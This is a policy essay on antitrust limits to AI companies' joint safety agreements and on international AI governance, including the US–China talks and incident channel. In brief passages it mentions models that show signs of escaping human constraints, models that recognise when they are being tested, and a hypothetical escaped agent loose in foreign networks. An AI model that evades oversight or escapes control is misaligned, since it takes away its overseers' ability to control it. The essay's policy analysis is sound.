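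Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit the computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable. Inspectors would have to decide which work counts, and companies would have an incentive to relabel capabilities research as safety research. The simplest rule would count all of a company's computing. Inspectors could check that from chip records alone, but it would also restrict safety research.

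## Can competitors lawfully agree on safety limits?

Competitors can break the law by agreeing to a safety limit, even one that inspectors can easily check. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is based on the idea that customers do best when rival companies decide separately what to sell, when and at what price. A minimum safety standard that companies negotiate can conflict with this idea because it replaces some of those separate decisions with a joint one. A standard that a legislature imposes does not raise this problem.

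AI companies that agree on safety limits risk being sued. On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei urged rivals to coordinate, three of their leaders publicly agreed. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

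### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Such an agreement is an understanding between separate companies that limits how they compete. It doesn't have to be written down, but it has to exist. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a case based only on rivals' similar behavior. The subscribers may struggle to show an agreement if their main evidence is one public essay and three public replies.

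Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. A few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts will not consider any justification for them.

Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

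The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private parties can sue too, so a promise by the federal government not to sue wouldn't remove the risk. Private parties who win usually collect three times their losses. If an illegal slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $5 each, the companies would owe $150 million.

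### Safety as a defense

The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, shoddy engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for customers, so the engineers could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing otherwise.

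Courts are more receptive to a restraint that helps customers choose. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court refused to condemn a dentists' group for restricting advertisements without a fuller review, because the restrictions might have protected patients from misleading claims. AI developers could similarly argue that a common safety test helps customers compare models. They would have much more trouble defending a rule by arguing that competition makes everyone careless, even though that is the main argument for shared minimum rules.

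Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that courts might be more lenient with AI developers than they were with the engineers, because a catastrophe caused by AI would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product. He doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in court to find out.

### Five kinds of cooperation

The ranking below follows from Felstead's analyses and these cases. The details of an agreement could move it up or down.

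| Form of cooperation | Legal exposure | What a court would ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing threat information | Lowest | Did the companies also share prices, costs or product plans? |
| Joint testing | Low | Did each company remain free to decide what to build and release? |
| Common standards | Low to moderate | Did the standard exclude rivals for reasons other than safety? |
| Agreed release conditions | High | Do customers benefit, and would a looser rule work as well? |
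| Coordinated slowdown | Highest | Did the companies agree to supply less? If so, the case may end there |

A developer can warn rivals that criminals have found a way around its model's safeguards without revealing much about its business plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats, though it was not written for dangers such as biological weapons. Congress has struggled to agree on a long-term renewal. A House draft from June 2026 would extend the law through fiscal 2035, ArcaMax reported.

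Joint testing is also fairly safe legally. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Testing unreleased models would be more useful but riskier, because each company might learn what its rival was about to launch. An independent tester could reduce that risk by telling each company only about its own model.

A 2004 law requires courts to judge organizations that develop standards by the rule of reason, but doesn't extend that protection to the companies taking part. Those companies can misuse a safety standard, as makers of steel electrical conduit did in 1980 when they packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. A jury found that this broke antitrust law, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to give one of the steel conduit makers immunity. The planned Standards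 Authority would face the same antitrust question if its rules kept out smaller competitors.

Release conditions affect customers more directly. Suppose five developers agree that none will release a model until an outsider has tested it for 30 days. Subscribers could complain that they get every new model a month late. The developers could answer that customers benefit from knowing a model is safe, but the subscribers could propose that the tester publish its findings and each developer choose its own release date. The developers' best reply is that any company that waited alone would lose business to its rivals, which is close to the argument the engineers made and lost.

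### Why a slowdown is the hardest case

An agreement to slow down directly limits output, because the companies develop or release less than they otherwise would. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements outright because they are so likely to harm competition. The Court made an exception for college sports, where teams have to agree on some rules before they can play, but it still struck down the limits on televised football. AI developers can't easily claim that exception, because they already sell models without an agreement to slow down.

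Felstead also compared versions of the coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but if the companies sign a contract to pause together, a court could condemn it outright. Separate contracts with one shared auditor are easier to defend, but they still require rivals to stop when one company's model fails a test.

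To work, a safety pause would need firm commitments, a duty for companies to notify each other, inspections and penalties for cheating. These features would also make the agreement easier to prove in court. Ordinary cartels often collapse because their members cheat, so a pause designed to prevent cheating would look to a judge like an unusually effective cartel.

### Routes to legality

The quickest route is guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors, and they have since asked for public comments on a replacement. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but an answer often takes months. Neither guidance nor a review would stop states or subscribers from suing.

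The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may be open to new ones. But he is wary of an antitrust exemption and said, speaking for himself, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want one while also lobbying for new regulations (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers another route by protecting joint research. Under the Act, courts apply the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses instead of tripling them. It suits joint testing but excludes agreements to restrict output. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that Congress amend the Act to allow such agreements when a specific danger triggers them, provided they are public, temporary and open to review.

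A government mandate is the legally safest way to set shared limits, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. Government encouragement does not give the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and accepted their scheme to raise prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it would not protect its signatories if they used their regular meetings to agree on a slowdown.

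### The Banks–Schiff bill

The most developed proposal for an exemption is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026)). A House version introduced the same day has nine co-sponsors, five of them Republicans (AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026)).

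Senator Jim Banks's office's *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presented it as a defense against Chinese espionage. The text goes much further. It covers six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea stealing, copying or weaponizing AI in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
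- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system;
- AI improving itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
- unauthorized access to AI that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries.

Companies could share information about these risks, help each other reduce them, and agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, protected only exchanges of information to coordinate such delays. The July bill protects the agreements themselves, so it could make even a coordinated slowdown legal.

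Before starting a delay, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their conduct had another purpose. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the covered risks overall, even if the companies meant well.

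No antitrust exemption for AI appears to have become law by early December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. Law360 reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad one. Amodei had publicly asked only for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

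The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a group of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

### Keeping price and market deals out

The bill's ban on price-fixing, market-sharing, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information applies only to the part about sharing information, not to the part that allows delays. If one developer agreed to hold back its coding agents while another held back its biology models, each citing a covered risk, they might have divided the market without ever discussing prices. A court would probably reject that deal because safety was not its only purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by applying the ban to both parts.

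Other changes would also make abuse harder:

- The Justice Department should have time to object before a delay begins. The bill requires notice but no waiting period.
- Each delay should expire after a fixed time unless the companies show that the danger remains.
- The public should see the main terms. The bill keeps the notices secret, which makes it hard for customers and smaller rivals to spot a bad deal.
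- An independent tester should handle sensitive data, so that rivals never see each other's prices, customers or launch plans.
- Every company should remain free to adopt stronger safeguards than the agreement requires.

### European competition law

An American exemption would not protect companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking this rule. But an agreement is legal if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market.

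Two cases show how this could apply to AI. In 1999 the Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models. Each maker could still exceed the shared minimum, and the Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A shared minimum safety standard would resemble the washing-machine agreement, but a coordinated slowdown would be harder to defend because it would limit technical development.

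### Is the legal fear real?

The best evidence against Hanley and Rao's charge that the exemption request is a ruse concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival's outputs. American companies lose money when Chinese developers do this to them, so they have a strong commercial reason to fight it together. Yet Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter it, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A company that cited antitrust law only to avoid costly safety work would gain nothing by citing it here.

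However, Meserole speaks for companies that want the law changed, and the Just Security article is by people who had advised the bill's sponsors. Its writers also acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

The companies have cooperated several times without an exemption. The Forum's members signed an agreement to share information in March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer, and six companies signed the White House Accord. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin working on common safety requirements.

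Fear of antitrust law is therefore a believable reason for companies not to agree to a joint pause, but a weak reason not to share warnings or write common tests. It gives a company no reason to avoid adding its own safeguards. Companies can also ask for a binding law together, because the U.S. Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying by competitors since 1961.

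## Can rival governments agree on common rules?

A national law avoids the antitrust problem but does not apply abroad, so American and Chinese developers will have the same minimum safety rules only if their governments agree on them or separately pass similar laws. Governments have met about AI safety since 2023 but so far have mostly produced declarations.

### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and to meet again. None of them took on a legal duty there or at the three summits that followed.

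| Summit | Who signed | What governments promised | Who declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To study the risks of frontier AI together | No major AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | To work on defining when a model's risks become severe | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organizations | To make AI open, inclusive, sustainable and safe | The United States and Britain |
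| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organizations | To cooperate voluntarily, largely on spreading AI's benefits | No major AI power |

Governments came closest to agreeing on minimum safety rules at the Seoul summit. Ministers said they would develop proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit, and sixteen companies promised to set their own. But the Paris statement contained no thresholds. France had named its event the AI Action Summit and given much of the agenda to jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest.

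The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The British government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

The United States signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit, where Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. His statement did not contradict the declaration, because the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives.

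After Seoul, the number of signatories grew while the safety content shrank. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this general problem the "law of the least ambitious program". When everyone has to agree, an agreement can be only as strict as the least willing government will accept. Suppose the maximum strictness each government would accept is a random number between 0 and 10. Among *n* governments, the lowest number is on average 10/(*n* + 1), which is 3.3 for two governments, 0.9 for ten and 0.1 for eighty. Real governments can persuade and pay each other, but strict minimum rules are still more likely to start with a few countries than with eighty.

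### Agreement among scientists

The summits did more to produce shared evidence than common rules. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) completed its second edition in time for the New Delhi summit. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise on it. The published list of those countries and organizations includes China but not the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations, though it notes that most risk management is still voluntary.

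Chinese and American developers also took part in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up after a meeting in May. Its contributors include employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. They want research on tests that still work when a model recognizes them, and on clear red lines for abilities that could undermine human control. A companion report lists ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people must be able to interrupt them.

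The group argues that countries can share this research while losing little or no competitive advantage. That helps explain why rivals could agree on it. But their agreement is weak evidence that they could also agree on minimum safety rules, because a rule that makes a developer hold back a model does create a competitive disadvantage.

### What the existing institutions can do

Nine countries and the EU launched a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name.

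For the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, partly to learn how differences in method affected the results. Later exercises covered ten languages and AI agents. If the institutes came to trust each other's methods, a developer could have a model tested once and several governments could accept the result. But the network cannot make developers submit their models for testing or act on the results, and China was not a founding member.

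The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI and opened it for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan have signed, but the treaty's duties don't apply in a country until it ratifies. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three by Council members, and a year after opening it still had not met that requirement.

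The treaty requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private companies, each government can choose either to apply the treaty's duties or to address the risks another way. The treaty also exempts national security and most research on systems that are not yet in use. A country could therefore comply fully while requiring very little of a frontier developer.

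In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which governments compare their approaches. The panel's 40 experts publish a yearly report on non-military AI but do not prescribe policy. The Assembly approved the list of panel members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. It scheduled the first two meetings of the Dialogue for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

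In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China wanted it to help developing countries gain access to AI and to coordinate governments' rules and technical standards.

| Body | Can it set a standard? | Can it inspect a developer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International network | It can develop common test methods, which nobody has to use | No, though a member such as the EU can under its own law |
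| Council of Europe convention | Yes, broad legal duties for countries that ratify | No |
| UN scientific panel | No, it advises | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | No, it is a forum | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed | It could coordinate voluntary standards | No |

None of these bodies can both write a safety standard for frontier models and check that developers meet it. The EU can do both, and its 27 members have in effect agreed on binding minimum rules. But they already shared a parliament, a court and a market when they began, and the United States and China share nothing similar.

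China and the United States also favor different bodies. China was not a founding member of the testing network, while the United States opposed the UN panel and is unlikely to accept standards from an organization in Shanghai. Any early agreement between them will probably have to come from direct talks.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first official AI dialogue in May 2024, but it produced no major agreement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a way to manage risks, while China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

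The two governments then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart it when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Domino Theory reported that both countries also signed a set of principles on emerging technologies at a G20 meeting in North Carolina before Xi's visit to Washington that September.

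Before the September visit, President Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But at the end of the visit the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China wrote "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts considered the new working groups useful for keeping disputes from escalating.

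On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in control of the technology (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Comparing methods would not commit either country to using them.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. President Trump told NBC that they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This agreement covers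 far more than the 2024 nuclear statement but is vaguer. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that someone supervises a system that picks its own targets.

### How far each government wants to go

On the same day, President Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). President Xi called at the meeting for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

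China's domestic plans partly support what President Xi said. Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion, though those rules mostly concern banned content. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover development as well as release. How much they restrain Chinese developers will depend on legal details that are not yet settled.

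The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, ran an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials never take such dangers seriously, but it does not show that they would slow their own companies down. A government that is behind in a race also has an obvious reason to warn against racing.

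American officials may suspect that China wants safety rules to help it catch up, and Chinese officials may suspect that the United States wants them to protect its lead. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) summed up the problem in its headline: "They each see the other as the problem".

### What the incident channel needs

The channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither had said publicly who would staff it, what would trigger an alert or what would happen after one (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

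A government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn anyone else. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven countries, had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the United States, California requires companies to report incidents to the state. Unless the company volunteers the information to the federal government as well, federal officials might hear of an escaped agent only after it had reached Chinese networks.

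Even a government that knows about an incident might keep quiet. Suppose a warning does it 1 unit of harm through embarrassment and exposed secrets, while silence does it 20 units of harm if the other country finds the agent and mistakes it for a deliberate attack. If the chance of that happening is *m*, warning is better when 20*m* is greater than 1, which means *m* is above 5 percent. The chance would easily exceed 5 percent for an agent loose in a foreign power grid, but not for one caught inside its developer's own network, although the other country could learn a lot from hearing about it. The channel could therefore work for emergencies without any inspectors, but it is unlikely to carry many reports of near misses.

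In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a permanent arrangement modeled partly on the two countries' military maritime talks. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. The proposed incident channel is narrow enough, but the wider dialogue covers AI's "risks and benefits", which could include almost any AI topic.

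The maritime talks also show that either government can close a channel in a political dispute, so it may be unavailable when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. China suspended the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until April 2024.

Both governments will also need agencies that can carry out an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize a response, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". In the United States, the Treasury is leading the talks, while the office that tests models lost its director in July.

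### What each side could gain

A narrow deal would not require two rival countries to trust each other much, because some AI accidents would hurt both. It might cover incident alerts, tests of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons, and basic protection of model weights against theft by criminals.

China would gain most from the alerts, because the worst known accidents of 2026 involved American models and Chinese networks could be among the next targets. The United States would gain more from tests of open-weight models, because the best of these are Chinese and the Singapore group estimates that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 3 to 12 months. If Washington shared early warnings and Beijing required tests before release, each side would get something it could not get alone.

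A common test would also burden some developers more than others. If a closed model fails, its developer can keep it on its own servers while engineers fix it, and can tighten its safeguards again after release. A Chinese company that publishes its weights has to get the safeguards right before release, because it can't change the copies people have downloaded. Beijing might reasonably see a common test as stricter for its companies than for American ones.

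### What export controls do to the chances

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and announced further limits on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The dispute over chips continued after the meeting (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Washington has also considered limiting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to Quartz (2026). In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, though the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

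Chip controls could help the United States reach an agreement with China, because it could offer to loosen them in return for safety rules. The controls have been negotiable before. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. But such a trade would also give Chinese developers more computing power, which the controls are meant to prevent.

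The controls also affect who would gain from a slowdown. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, and a two-year freeze would hold the gap there. If the gap would otherwise shrink by three months a year, it would be down to two months after two years, so China would give up six months of catching up under the freeze. If the gap would otherwise grow by three months a year, it would reach 14 months, so the United States would give up six months of extra lead.

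Washington has reason to think its chip controls will widen the gap, and Beijing has reason to think its own chip industry will close it. If both are confident, both will expect to lose from a freeze, although only one of them can be right. A common test that delays every release by a month avoids this problem because it leaves the gap at about eight months. Chip controls are therefore a much bigger obstacle to a joint slowdown than to a minimum safety standard, as long as the two governments can negotiate over chips and safety separately. That may be difficult, because they held their September AI talks as part of trade consultations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

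### Do soft agreements lead to binding ones?

One view of this record is that soft agreements are the first stage of binding ones. Governments learn to talk to each other, build institutions and agree on facts, and then accept duties they would have refused at the start. The opposite view is that soft agreements replace binding ones, because leaders can sign something, take credit for acting and face less pressure to do more.

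If the first view is right, later agreements should be more specific than earlier ones, and some should become law. If the second is right, later agreements should repeat or weaken earlier ones, and governments should keep signing them while rejecting binding rules.

| Step | Which view it fits | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley declaration | Builds | It led to the scientific report, and the safety institutes grew up around it |
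| Seoul company commitments | Builds, in part | The EU, California and New York later required published safety frameworks |
| Seoul plan for risk thresholds | Replaces | Governments announced the work but adopted no thresholds in Paris |
| Paris and New Delhi declarations | Replaces | More governments signed texts that asked less of developers |
| Joint tests | Builds, slowly | Members are developing methods that a later rule could use |
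| Council of Europe convention | Mixed | It is binding, but lets governments decide how to treat private companies |
| US–China incident channel | Builds, so far | It is more specific than anything the 2024 dialogue produced |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Replaces, unless defined | President Trump endorsed them while opposing robust regulation |

The Seoul commitments are the best evidence for the first view, but legislatures turned them into law one at a time, without an international agreement. The European Commission had already proposed the AI Act three years before Seoul. California and New York adopted the duty to publish a framework, but not the more demanding promise to hold back a dangerous model.

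The second view is right about what happened at the summits after Seoul, but it is harder to show that the declarations caused the lack of binding rules. The Trump administration opposes global regulation on principle and would probably have rejected a treaty even without a declaration on offer. If so, the nonbinding agreements did not displace anything stronger, and the working contacts they created are a small gain.

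Some older treaties that started weak were strengthened later, but others were not. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that set no limits on any chemical, and they added binding limits in Montreal two years later. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was binding from the start but had no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating a way to check compliance, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would expose secrets without catching cheats.

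A minimum safety standard for AI resembles the ban on biological weapons in that the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, and the same data center can run a safe model or an unsafe one. The United States and China could agree on a common standard fairly soon and then, like the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, spend decades without a way to check whether anyone was complying.
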